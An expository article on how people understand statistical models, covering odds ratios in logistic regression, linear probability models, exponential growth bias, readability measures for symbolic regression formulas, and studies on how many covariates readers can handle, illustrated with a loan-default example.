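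One more missed payment adds 0.7 to her score. Adding to the exponent multiplies the odds, so her new odds are e^0.1 × e^0.7, and e^0.7 is about 2. Each missed payment therefore roughly doubles the odds of default, whoever the applicant is. Statisticians call this multiplier an odds ratio.

The effect on the probability does depend on the applicant. Compare her with a steadier man who has no missed payments, debts at 10% of his income and 10 years in his job, which gives him a score of −2.7:

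| Further missed payments | Usual applicant | Steadier applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 35.4% |

The first additional payment adds 16.5 percentage points to her probability and 5.6 to his. Each later payment adds less than the one before to her probability, and more than the one before to his.

This is because the curve from scores to probabilities is shaped like a stretched S, almost flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. Voas and Watt (2024), in *The odds are it's wrong*, illustrate this with home advantage in football. Playing at home may help Liverpool a good deal against an equally strong team, but it hardly matters against amateurs, whom Liverpool would beat anywhere.

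Agresti, Tarantola and Varriale (2023), in *Simple Ways to Interpret Effects in Modeling Binary Data*, give the steepness as weight × p × (1 − p), which is largest when the probability p is one half. Each unit of a covariate can therefore add at most a quarter of its weight to the probability. For missed payments, which have a weight of 0.7, the maximum is 0.7 ÷ 4, or 17.5 percentage points. The usual applicant's rate is close to this maximum, but the steadier applicant's starts at only about 4 points.

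In logistic regression, each covariate adds its own term to the log-odds, but the curve that converts the total to a probability makes each covariate's effect depend on the others. A loan officer who wants to know how much a missed payment changes somebody's probability therefore also has to know that person's debts and job tenure. The same is true of additive models that fit a curve to each covariate, whose graphs usually show log-odds when the outcome is a yes or a no.

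### Double the odds, twice as likely

People often read an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely". Voas and Watt illustrate the mistake with an exam that 60% of men pass. If the odds ratio for women relative to men is 2, the odds of passing are 1.5 for men and 3 for women, so 75% of women pass. Women are therefore 1.25 times as likely to pass as men. They cannot be twice as likely, because that would require a pass rate of 120%.

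Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities does little harm when the outcome is rare. If 10% of men and 15% of women have had depression, the odds ratio is 1.59 and the ratio of probabilities is 1.5. When the outcome is common, the two can differ greatly. With pass rates of 92% and 98%, the odds ratio is 4.26, while the ratio of probabilities is 1.07.

Experts also mistake odds ratios for ratios of probabilities. Voas and Watt cite a review by Holcomb and colleagues of two leading obstetrics and gynaecology journals, in which 39 of 151 studies with odds ratios (26%) interpreted them this way without justification. A medical statistics textbook made the same error in its first two editions, after explaining the difference. Agresti and colleagues have seen even statisticians make it.

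Researchers who understand odds may write statements such as "the odds for women are twice as high", which are correct but, as Voas and Watt complain, mean little on their own. Others learn that they should convert odds to probabilities but find the steps too complicated.

### Logged covariates and compounding effects

A lender can also take the logarithm of a covariate before weighting it. Suppose a second model estimates the odds that a customer will repay a loan early, and one term in its score is 0.5 × ln(income). Doubling a customer's income adds ln 2, about 0.69, to its logarithm and so adds about 0.35 to her score, whether she goes from 20,000 to 40,000 or from 40,000 to 80,000. A rise of 1,000 adds 0.024 at an income of 20,000 but only 0.006 at 80,000.

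Taking the logarithm of a covariate suits quantities that people already compare in percentages, as they often do with pay. If the logarithm of income has a weight of 0.5, the odds of repaying early are proportional to the square root of income, so a customer with four times the income has twice the odds. The weight is the same in euros and in cents, because changing the currency unit only alters the constant. The drawbacks are that readers have to recognise the logarithm and that it is undefined for an income of zero.

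Exponentials have the opposite effect, turning equal steps in a covariate into repeated multiplication. Medical models, such as the cardiovascular model PREDICT, often estimate a hazard, which is the rate at which an event happens among people who haven't yet had it. If the hazard of a heart attack rises by 7.5% with each year of age, it rises by 106% over ten years (1.075^10 = 2.06), rather than the 75% someone might expect, because each rise applies to a hazard that has already grown. Over thirty years the hazard becomes nearly nine times as high, whereas adding the yearly rises together would slightly more than triple it.

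Like an odds ratio, a hazard ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of a group would have a heart attack within some period, doubling the hazard throughout that period squares the share who avoid one, from 60% to 36%. So 64% have a heart attack, rather than the 80% that doubling the probability would give.

In a logistic model, a covariate's effect on the odds compounds, but the probability curve flattens as it nears 0% or 100%, which limits the change in probability. Voas and Watt imagine students who study for 15 hours a week on average, 68% of whom pass. Each extra hour multiplies the odds of passing by 1.2, so ten extra hours multiply them by 6.2, but the pass rate rises only to 93%.

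### Straight lines in place of the curve

If the curve causes the trouble, the lender could replace it. In *Rethinking Log Odds*, Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) propose replacing it with three straight lines: a flat line at 0, a sloping line through 50%, and a flat line at 1. They found the slope that minimizes the total squared gap between these lines and the curve. With that slope, the sloping line runs from a score of about −2.6 to about 2.6 for every model.

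The method requires no retraining. The lender divides the constant and every weight by 5.2 (twice 2.6), adds one half, and replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. For the loan model, in percentages:

risk of default = 11.5 + 13.46 × missed payments + 0.577 × debt − 1.92 × years in the job

A missed payment now adds about 13.5 percentage points to the risk, and anyone who understands percentages can use that fact. The usual applicant's risk is 51.9%, close to the original 52.5%, and another missed payment raises it to 65.4%, compared with 69.0% originally.

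The new model works less well for the steadier applicant. The formula gives him a risk of −1.9%, which the lender has to replace with 0. His original risk was 6.3%, so about 63 in a thousand borrowers like him would default, but the new model treats them all as perfectly safe. One more missed payment takes him from 0 to 11.5%, a smaller increase than the stated 13.5 points.

*Are logistic models really interpretable*, a later paper by the same researchers, acknowledges that the method turns risks below about 7% into 0 and risks above about 93% into 1. On public credit and bankruptcy data, the method lowered AUC by at most 0.3 percentage points. A small loss was to be expected, because straightening the curve of a simple additive model doesn't change how it ranks borrowers, apart from creating ties at 0 and 1. The effect on the probabilities was somewhat larger, though still small on average.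 On data from one lending platform, about 80% of the more flexible models' predictions became exactly 0 or 1, and no lender should want to give its staff predictions that certain.

### Thirty-six specialists and an unnamed model

The paper also tested whether straight lines are easier to understand. The researchers sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own bank, JPMorgan. Forty-six people replied, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 36 who finished the training questions and answered enough of the rest.

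Each of six scenarios showed the constants and weights of two small two-covariate models, an input, and both models' outputs for that input. One covariate then changed, and participants predicted for each model whether the output would rise or fall (the direction task) and by roughly how much (the magnitude task), choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know" for the magnitude. Model B was a logistic regression and Model A was its straight-line version, but nobody told the participants what kinds of models these were or that they were related.

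In one scenario, a covariate rose by 3.455. Its weight in Model A was 0.058, and multiplying the two gives the correct change in output, about 0.2. Its weight in Model B was 0.301, but there the change also depends on the starting output. The output rose by about 0.13 from 0.088 in this scenario, and by about 0.17 from 0.686 in another scenario with the same rise in the covariate.

| Result | Finding |
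|---|---|
| Direction | Success rate 3 to 16 percentage points higher for straight lines (95% confidence interval) |
| Magnitude | Success rate 23 to 50 percentage points higher for straight lines (95% confidence interval) |
| Easiest model to use | "Neither" was the most common answer; 13 people chose straight lines and one chose the logistic model |

Participants mostly got the size of the change right for the straight-line models. For the logistic models, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers.

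The paper concludes that skilled people can't reliably reproduce what a small logistic model does when they have its weights, but its participants had the weights without the formula. However skilled they are, people who don't know that a model is logistic can't convert its scores to probabilities unless they guess the curve from the training examples. Model A only required them to multiply the weight by the change, which is the obvious thing to try. The experiment is good evidence that publishing weights alone is not enough. It can't show how well the same specialists would have done with one added line saying that the model was a logistic regression.

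The small difference in the direction task is also somewhat suspect, because a weight has the same sign in both models and the question was therefore equally easy for each. Model A was the straight-line version in every scenario, so question order or tiredness may explain some of the difference. They could hardly explain the much larger difference in the magnitude task.

### Von Hippel and Allison on probabilities and odds

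Some statisticians avoid the curve by fitting a weighted sum directly to outcomes coded as 0 or 1, which gives a linear probability model. A weight of 0.05 then means 5 percentage points. Von Hippel (2015), in *Linear vs. Logistic Probability Models*, considers this its main advantage and writes of the logistic model, "I've never met anyone with any intuition for log odds." He thinks people believe they understand odds but don't. If a campaign doubles your odds of voting and your probability was 40%, it rises to 57%, which hardly anyone can tell without doing some arithmetic.

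Von Hippel originally recommended the linear model when probabilities stay between about 20% and 80%, where the curve is nearly straight, though its slope is about a third lower at 20% than at 50%. In *When Can You Fit a Linear Probability Model?* (2017), he extended the advice to any narrow range of probabilities. One example was obesity among young schoolchildren, which rose from 9% to 13% over the ages he studied. The linear model let him report that the probability of obesity rose by about 1 percentage point per month during the summer.

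Von Hippel does not recommend the linear model for everything. When he used thirty years of data from a horse race to predict upsets from the number of starters, the linear model gave some probabilities above 1. He has also built models of fraud and default, and says a logistic model is more natural there because accurate probabilities matter more than readable weights. His advice therefore supports the lender's use of a logistic model.

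Allison (2017), in *In Defense of Logit*, agrees that most researchers find differences in probability more intuitive, but attributes this partly to habit. He believes most people could get comfortable with odds after a little training and experience. Odds of 2 for catching a cold, for example, mean that two people catch one for every person who doesn't. Odds also allow comparisons that probabilities don't. If one person has a 60% probability of voting, another person's probability can't be twice as high, but their odds can be.

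Allison prefers the logistic model mainly because he expects odds ratios to be more stable across times and populations. A straight line fitted to part of an S-curve will be steep if most of the data lie near 50% and shallow if they lie near 0% or 100%. This can create interactions that a logistic model doesn't need. Allison used a health survey of 10,335 Americans to predict who had diabetes. The logistic model gave no clear evidence that the difference between Black people and others varied with age. In the linear model, the difference grew from 0.4 percentage points at age 20 to 7.4 at age 74.

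Allison prefers the first description, but the two are compatible, and which is more useful depends on the reader. A researcher looking for a constant pattern may want the odds ratio, while a clinic planning for patients needs to know that the gap means many more extra cases among the old than the young.

Odds ratios are also unstable. Agresti and colleagues point out that a covariate's logistic weight typically changes when the model gains or loses another covariate, even if the two are unrelated. Suppose debt has a standard deviation of 40 points and no connection with missed payments. By an approximation they cite, dropping debt from the loan model would shrink the weight on missed payments from 0.7 to about 0.58. An auditor who compared the two versions might wrongly conclude that the lender had become more lenient about missed payments. In an ordinary linear model, the weight would stay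 the same. A reader of Allison's article raised this kind of problem as a reason to prefer linear models, and Allison replied that it makes no sense to switch to a model known to be wrong.

Allison offers no experiment to support his view that intuition follows familiarity. Voas and Watt mention that people who bet on horses use odds all the time. On the other hand, researchers publishing in the obstetrics journals presumably had some training in odds ratios, and a quarter of them still misread the ratios. They may have learned to calculate odds without ever practising the head counts that Allison has in mind, so his view remains plausible but untested.

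### Guessing where growth leads

Experiments on exponential growth give some idea of how well people handle repeated multiplication. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend an exponential series by intuition, and 90% gave less than half the correct value for the tenth year. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a later study, restates their model, in which people apply a constant growth factor, as they should, but typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would continue a series that doubles at every step as if it grew by about 15% per step.

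The difficulty varies between people and between series. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, about a quarter of participants who saw numbers gave answers in line with the statistical norm, and people did considerably better with falling series than with rising ones.

Stango and Zinman gave the error its usual definition, the "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*), and applied it to household finance. Savings of 1,000 at 5% interest grow to about 7,000 in 40 years, but someone who adds 50 for each year would estimate only 3,000. In an experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

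*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a test with real figures from the pandemic. In March 2020, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, their guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

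People may have even more trouble judging the benefit of slowing exponential growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* asked people to predict cases under fast and slow growth, and also how many cases slower growth would avoid. The last answer should equal the difference between the two predictions, but 66% or 76% of the people analysed, depending on how the questions were framed, gave a smaller number. If this applies to medical risk, a patient might underestimate the benefit of lowering a covariate even more than she underestimates the danger of leaving it high.

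In these experiments people extended a series rather than read a model, and in a logistic model only the odds keep growing exponentially. But assuming that each missed payment adds the same number of percentage points would mislead the loan officer too. If he knows that the first missed payment raises the steadier applicant's probability from 6.3% to 11.9%, he might expect three to raise it to about 23%, but the model gives 35.4%. For the usual applicant, the same assumption gives too high a probability, 102%.

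### Charts with logarithmic axes

Exponential growth climbs ever more steeply on a chart with an ordinary axis, but a logarithmic axis turns it into a straight line, which may help people see the growth. On an ordinary axis, the distance from 0 to 2,500 is the same as from 2,500 to 5,000, while on a logarithmic axis, the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that with logarithmic axes, people were better at anticipating growth of around 31%, and their predictions no longer depended on the range of the axis.

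During the pandemic, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* published logarithmic charts of deaths, while the *Washington Post* and Vox used linear ones, according to *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. That study found that the choice of scale affected people's responses, but *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found no effect on support for confinement.

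The studies measured different things, so they needn't contradict each other. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 10,000 to 20,000 deaths looks no bigger than the step from 10 to 20, so someone can extend a straight line correctly and still misjudge how many people have died. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* concludes that a linear or logarithmic axis can strongly affect how people interpret the data when it doesn't suit the context.

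Log-odds involve a similar trade-off. They make the effects of covariates constant and easy to compare, but they hide how much each covariate changes the quantity people care about.

Some evidence also suggests that training helps, though not everyone equally. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with more and less mathematical education did equally well before a short lesson, but those with more learned more from it. This is more consistent with Allison's optimism about researchers than with the hope that loan applicants could be taught log-odds.

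### Giving people probabilities

The lender can keep the logistic model's accurate curve and convert the results into readable numbers before showing them to anyone.

The easiest way to explain a covariate's effect to one applicant is to run the model twice. "Your estimated risk is 52.5%, and with one more missed payment it would be 69.0%" is exact, and she can understand it without logarithms. A few such pairs for typical applicants would also show a new officer that the effect varies. But each pair holds only for applicants with the same score, so an auditor would need very many of them to check the model.

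A reader who has only a published odds ratio can use a shortcut from Voas and Watt. Suppose 20% of borrowers with no missed payments default, and the odds ratio is 2:

1. Convert the 20% to odds: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.
2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.
3. Convert back: 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 33%.

The result is an estimate of how often the same borrowers would default if they had each missed one payment and were otherwise unchanged. It is approximate, and some statisticians reject the method because it is biased and its margins of error are hard to calculate correctly. Voas and Watt reply that better methods are too sophisticated for many of the people who need an answer.

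To summarize a covariate's effect across a whole population in one number, researchers can use an average marginal effect. They calculate how much the probability changes for each person in the data when that covariate changes, then take the average. Agresti and colleagues did this for a logistic model of who had a job, using records of 72,225 Italians under 65. The weight for being a woman was −0.644. The average marginal effect was much easier to understand: the probability of having a job was 14.1 percentage points lower for women, almost the same as the 13.9 points in a linear probability model.

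The method also works for additive models with curves. In a study of whether nesting female horseshoe crabs attracted extra males, each centimetre of shell width raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the logistic model and 8.5 in a model with a curve for width. But Agresti and colleagues warn that a single number may be too simple if the effect varies a lot or changes direction.

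The average may also not match any applicant. If half the lender's applicants were like the usual one and half were like the steadier one, a missed payment would raise the risk by 16.5 points for the first group and 5.6 for the second, an average of about 11. That average would help a manager estimate how many missed payments at once would affect the bank, but it would mislead either applicant about their own risk.

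Natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages, come closest to Allison's way of explaining odds. Out of 100 borrowers like the steadier applicant, about 6 default and 94 repay. With one more missed payment, 12 default and 88 repay. Each sentence shows both the probability and the odds, so the reader can check that the odds have roughly doubled. But an officer who remembers only that a missed payment turns 6 defaults into 12 will still misjudge its effect for borrowers like the usual applicant, among whom it raises defaults from about 53 to 69 in 100.

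## Nested formulas: attempts to measure which operations are hard

With logistic regression, the lender chose the form of the model in advance and only had to fit the weights. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. *rEGGression* (2025) describes it as a search for a mathematical formula that approximates a set of data points, which spares experts the tedious work of trying one kind of curve after another. Applied to the lender's records, symbolic regression might return a weighted sum, or something like the awkward formula with the logarithm and the square root.

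A common way to search for formulas is genetic programming, which imitates evolution. The software starts with random formulas, favours those that fit the data best, swaps parts between them, makes random changes, and repeats this for many generations. If only accuracy counts, the formulas tend to grow until they are unreadable. Researchers therefore often set two goals, accuracy and readability, and let the user choose among the formulas that no other formula beats on both. People can't rate each of thousands of candidates, so the software needs a measure of readability that it can calculate.

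The usual measure is size, the total number of covariates, constants and operations. The original loan formula has a size of 13 (three covariates, four constants and six operations), and the awkward one has a size of 16. Size therefore barely distinguishes a formula that a loan officer can read at a glance from one where she can't easily tell how a missed payment affects the result.

### A survey of a thousand random formulas

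Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to derive a better measure from people's answers to an online quiz. They generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, some constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. They advertised the quiz to university departments and on social media. In about 35 days, 334 people answered eight questions each, for a total of 2,672 answers.

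Half the questions were about simulatability. In one, people had to find the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1) ÷ cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The answer is −41, because cos(3.14) is about −1. In others, people had to choose the graph that matched a formula.

The researchers used the other half of the questions to test decomposability, asking how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. For example, what happens to 5 × √sin(x − 3.14) as x goes from −1 to 1? The formula stays within limits but isn't always defined, because the sine is negative for about half the range and a negative number has no real square root. Every question had four options, and people also rated their confidence in each answer.

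The researchers grouped formulas with the same four counts:

- size, as defined above
- the number of operations
- the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and square roots
- the number of consecutive compositions of non-arithmetic operations, as when a formula takes the square root of a sine

For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a weighted sum to predict the result as a percentage:

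readability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive compositions

The score makes it possible to compare quite different changes to a formula:

| Change | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic operations | Consecutive compositions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add another weighted covariate, such as "+ 0.2 × z" | +4 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
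| Replace x with sin(x) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Replace x with √sin(x) | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | 12.7 |

Adding a sine lowers the score more than adding two covariates, and adding two nested functions lowers it about as much as adding seven covariates. Part of that drop comes from the nesting itself, because two functions applied to separate covariates would lower the score by only 8.2 points.

The original loan formula scores 73.5. If only direct nesting counts as a composition, the awkward formula scores 61.2, about the same as a weighted sum with ten covariates. These scores fit the earlier comparison of the two formulas much better than their sizes do.

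### How far to trust the score

The fitted sum explains about half the variation between 73 groups of formulas, with an average error of 26%. It may be good enough to sort thousands of candidates roughly, but a difference of two or three points between two particular formulas means little. The separate weights are also less certain than they look, because adding a sine raises three of the four counts at once, which makes it hard to tell from the data how much of the difficulty to attribute to each.

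Virgolin and colleagues used the score in a search that could include logarithms and powers of e, although the quiz contained neither. The score gives a logarithm the same penalty as a sine, even though people have particular trouble with exponential growth. No formula in the quiz had more than four variables, so the penalty of 1.8 points per covariate is a guess for longer sums. A weighted sum with 44 covariates would score below zero, which is impossible for a share of correct answers multiplied by confidence.

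The variables in the quiz were also just letters. An economist may find the logarithm of income natural, and an engineer may see at once that a sine describes a vibration. The quiz measures how hard these operations are for people without such knowledge, who may also have forgotten basic trigonometry, such as the cosine of 3.14.

The score doesn't show which operations are hard, either. Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming*, point out that it distinguishes only between arithmetic and non-arithmetic operations and leaves out the number of different covariates. Replacing every covariate in a long sum with the same one would not change the sum's score. They also describe an older system by La Cava and colleagues that gives each operation between 1 and 4 points, based on its mathematical complexity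 rather than on tests with people.

On 13 datasets, Virgolin and colleagues compared searches that used their score with searches that used size alone. For a given balance between accuracy and readability, the formulas found with their score were as accurate as the others or significantly more accurate. They call these formulas "arguably" more interpretable, but they did not test this on readers.

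Brotto Rebuli and colleagues tried eight measures on six datasets and judged the resulting formulas themselves. On one dataset, the most accurate formula from the search with Virgolin's score contained no covariates, so it was very easy to read but gave everyone the same prediction. When the search treated the four counts as separate goals instead of adding them up, it produced the formulas the researchers considered best for four of the six datasets. When it minimised only the non-arithmetic operations, or only their compositions, the formulas became too big to analyse, because neither measure penalised long chains of ordinary arithmetic.

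Recent work still mostly uses simpler measures. *SatelliteFormula* (2025), which looks for formulas in satellite images, treats size as a key indicator of interpretability. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) counts the separate expressions in each model, usually fewer than ten, and limits the size of each one.

*Dimension Reduction for Symbolic Regression* (2025) instead reports how often a search finds the true formula in test problems where researchers know it. This is a sensible test for software meant to discover laws of nature, but a true law can be hard to read. A lender also couldn't use the test, because nobody knows the true formula for loan default.

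### Ten seconds to remember a formula

An older experiment gives almost the opposite ranking to Virgolin's. Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, showed 25 formulas, for ten seconds each, to 20 people with graduate-level training. After each formula disappeared, participants wrote it down from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). The last column of the table gives Virgolin's score for two of the formulas.

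| Formula | Rated difficulty | Correct copies, out of 20 | Virgolin's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x | 0.75 | 1 | 70.8 |
| e^√log(t²) | 0.25 | 19 | At most 56.7 |

The weighted sum is much harder to memorise because it consists of five arbitrary pairs of numbers and letters. The nested formula is short enough to copy without thinking about what it does. It has no real value when t is between −1 and 1, because the logarithm of t² is then negative (or undefined, at 0) and has no real square root. Someone could copy the formula correctly without noticing this, but Virgolin's quiz tests people on this kind of behaviour. A loan officer has the formula in front of her, so the quiz is closer to her situation than the memory test.

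Still, Icke and Rosenberg's results show a gap in Virgolin's score, which has no penalty for nesting ordinary arithmetic. Participants rated y ÷ (((t² + u) × z) + x), which has brackets inside brackets, at 0.61. They rated (t + u + x) × (y − z), which is nearly as long but has no nested brackets, at only 0.38.

Repetition also seems to help. A string of four logarithms, added and subtracted, got a rating of 0.38, while a formula of the same size that used only arithmetic but mixed operations got 0.63.

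The number of operations alone explained 80% of the variation in ratings. Icke and Rosenberg also fitted their own formula, in which greater length and deeper nesting make an expression harder and splitting it into small blocks makes it easier. The formula matches the ratings very closely, but they fitted its four weights and a constant to only 25 expressions.

### Formulas at work in spreadsheets

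In *Measuring Spreadsheet Formula Understandability*, Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2012) showed 15 formulas from real financial spreadsheets to 40 employees of Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, all of whom used Excel at least weekly. Participants rated how well they understood each formula, explained it in words, and listed every cell it depended on, directly or indirectly.

The more deeply nested a formula was, the worse people explained it. The correlation was −0.88, stronger than for any other property. The number of cells a formula referred to made no clear difference. One formula added up 41 cells in a single column, and people found it easy, presumably because they could take in the column as a whole.

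Conditional operations such as IF also appeared to make formulas harder, and one participant said he still had to look twice at them. But this result is doubtful. In the published data, one formula with an IF is marked as having no conditional, while two formulas with exponentials or logarithms and no IF are marked as having one. Three of the four formulas marked as conditional contain an exponential or a logarithm, so the correlation may partly reflect the difficulty of those functions.

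The study also used only 15 formulas, too few to separate the effect of nesting from the effects of other features that came with it. The most deeply nested formula, for example, also had 18 references and four exponentials. Even so, the result agrees with Virgolin's on the importance of nesting, and the participants knew the field and could see the spreadsheet around each formula.

Spreadsheet users can also spread nesting over several cells. If one cell refers to a second, which refers to a third, each formula may be short while the whole calculation is long. Hermans and colleagues found that such chains hardly affected people's ratings or explanations, but made it much harder to find all the cells involved (a correlation of −0.79). For six formulas, the typical participant said they understood the formula well and could change it, but listed only the cells it referred to directly. Someone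 who changes a formula without knowing where its inputs come from can easily introduce an error.

### Giving names to the steps

A lender could do the same with its awkward formula and write it in steps:

debt factor = e^(debt ÷ 20)

weighted payments = missed payments × debt factor

job divisor = 1 + √years

risk score = −0.75 + ln(1 + weighted payments) ÷ job divisor

The usual applicant's debt factor is 7.4, her weighted payments are 14.8 and her job divisor is 3.2, so she again scores about 0.1.

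Programmers face the same choice between one long expression and several short ones. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) tested both on 113 people, most of whom had worked as programmers for at least three years. Participants read six short mathematical functions and suggested a name for each to show they understood it. Each function had three versions: one with compound expressions, one split into steps with meaningless names such as "tmp1", and one split into steps with meaningful names.

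For five of the six functions, people did better with meaningful names than with compound expressions, but the difference was clear by itself only for the hardest function, which checks whether a triangle has a right angle. About 73% of people understood the version with meaningful names, compared with only 31% for the compound version. The names made no difference for a function that sorts numbers, which nearly everyone understood either way.

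Splitting an expression was less useful when its parts had meaningless names. It seemed to help with the triangle, but for two other functions, people did somewhat worse with the split version than with the compound expression. Cates and colleagues conclude that good names matter more than splitting.

This is a problem for the lender's four steps. "Mean" is a good name for a step in calculating how spread out some numbers are, because programmers already know what a mean is. But "debt factor" doesn't describe anything a loan officer already knows, so it may help her little more than "tmp1" would. The steps also create the kind of chain that Hermans and colleagues' participants lost track of. An officer who reads only the last line may not realise that debt affects the score.

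### Products of powers

Some formulas look complicated but have a simple structure. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, studied a model that raises each covariate to its own power and multiplies the results. In a version that predicts loan defaults, one factor is the interest received so far to the power 1.92, and another is the total repaid to the power −1.77. The logarithm of such a product is a weighted sum of the logged covariates, with the powers as weights. Doubling the interest received therefore multiplies the product by about 3.8, whatever the values of the other covariates.

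The formula's result is in log-odds, and it is always positive because all the factors and the constant in front are positive. As written, the formula therefore gives every borrower a default probability above 50%, although only about 10% of the borrowers in the data defaulted. A reader who understands every factor could easily miss this problem. The formula can still rank borrowers well, and a lender can recalibrate the probabilities afterwards.

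Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people, mostly AI researchers and finance or risk professionals, four versions of this model and of another that detects fraud:

- the product of powers, cut down to the most important covariates
- a sentence that says which covariates have to be high or low
- a scorecard, which gives points for each condition that is true
- a tally, which just counts the true conditions

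People found all three simpler versions easier than the product. But when the researchers asked how a particular condition affected the prediction, 92% to 100% of answers were correct for every version, including the product. To answer that question, a reader only has to notice whether a power is positive or negative. Virgolin's questions about values and ranges would probably have distinguished between the versions better.

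The finance professionals chose the sentence as the most practical version in 57% of cases, while the AI researchers chose a scorecard or tally in 72%. Participants may not have noticed that the sentence, which predicts default when interest received is high, total payment is low and so on, doesn't specify how high or low, or what to do if only some of the conditions hold. The study tested its accuracy with a hidden formula that multiplies or divides by each covariate and that readers could not work out from the sentence.

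The scorecard and tally give complete instructions, but they turn each number into a yes or a no and lose much of the model's accuracy. On the loan data, the product scored 0.89, the formula behind the sentence 0.64, the scorecard 0.33 and the tally 0.30, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.10. The researchers deliberately used the middle value of each covariate as its cut-off, so a lender that chose its cut-offs more carefully might lose less accuracy.

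## How many covariates a person can take in

Lumadjeng and colleagues made their formulas easier to understand partly by keeping only the most important covariates. Many researchers prefer sparse models, which use few covariates, because they assume that people can't cope with long ones. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) observe in *COGAM* that researchers typically let whoever develops the application decide how many covariates to use.

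### Seven items, or four

People who give a number often say seven, which comes from Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The article covers two limits. The span of immediate memory is the number of items, such as digits, that a person can repeat right after hearing them. The span of absolute judgement is the number of categories a person can tell apart when judging one thing at a time, such as the pitch of a single tone. Both came out near seven, but Miller suspected that this was only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

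Neither limit is about reading a model. Even so, when Sokol and Vogt discuss how large explanations should be, they cite Miller for the claim that people can hold only five to nine objects in working memory, the memory they use while thinking. Lage and colleagues also cite him, but add that only experiments with explanations can settle how short an explanation has to be. The number is also uncertain. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller’s Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, finds it odd that rather little research on the number followed for about 40 years. His own 2001 estimate was about four chunks.

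Neither estimate specifies how much a chunk contains. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This grouping reduces nine items to three only for someone who has heard of the agencies.

Limits on memory do not directly limit the size of a written model, because a loan officer who forgets a term can look at it again. To calculate a score, she only has to remember the running total and the current term, whether the formula has 3 terms or 300. An applicant who hears the reasons for a refusal over the telephone relies much more on memory, and American guidance to lenders suggests giving no more than four reasons.

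Memory also matters more when covariates interact, because a reader can't consider them one at a time. In 2005, Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret interactions of up to five variables. If a model adds up five yes-or-no covariates, a reader has five effects to learn, but if all five interact, each covariate can have a different effect for each of the 16 combinations of the other four. Someone might therefore understand a sum of twenty terms easily but struggle with an interaction of five.

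### Two covariates against eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of the effect of the number of covariates. In four experiments, 3,800 people online estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood, nearly all of them with help from a model that was a weighted sum of covariates. In the first experiment, one version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other added six more covariates, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions.

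The researchers mostly chose flats for which the two versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. The versions were also about equally accurate, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the model looked.

Participants practised on ten flats, then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw two covariates and their weights guessed most accurately, while those who saw eight covariates and their weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but found the same pattern in the second experiment, with 750 new participants. People without weights may have guessed from the examples they had seen, while people with eight weights tried to do the arithmetic and lost track.

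The two versions differed in more than length, though. The longer one had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to make up for counting bedrooms and bathrooms separately, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues admit that this may have confused people. The experiments also can't show whether performance drops suddenly after four covariates, or after seven, or gets slightly worse with each one.

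Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary flats, people who saw the short formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw neither it nor any weights. On average, they would all have done better by copying the model.

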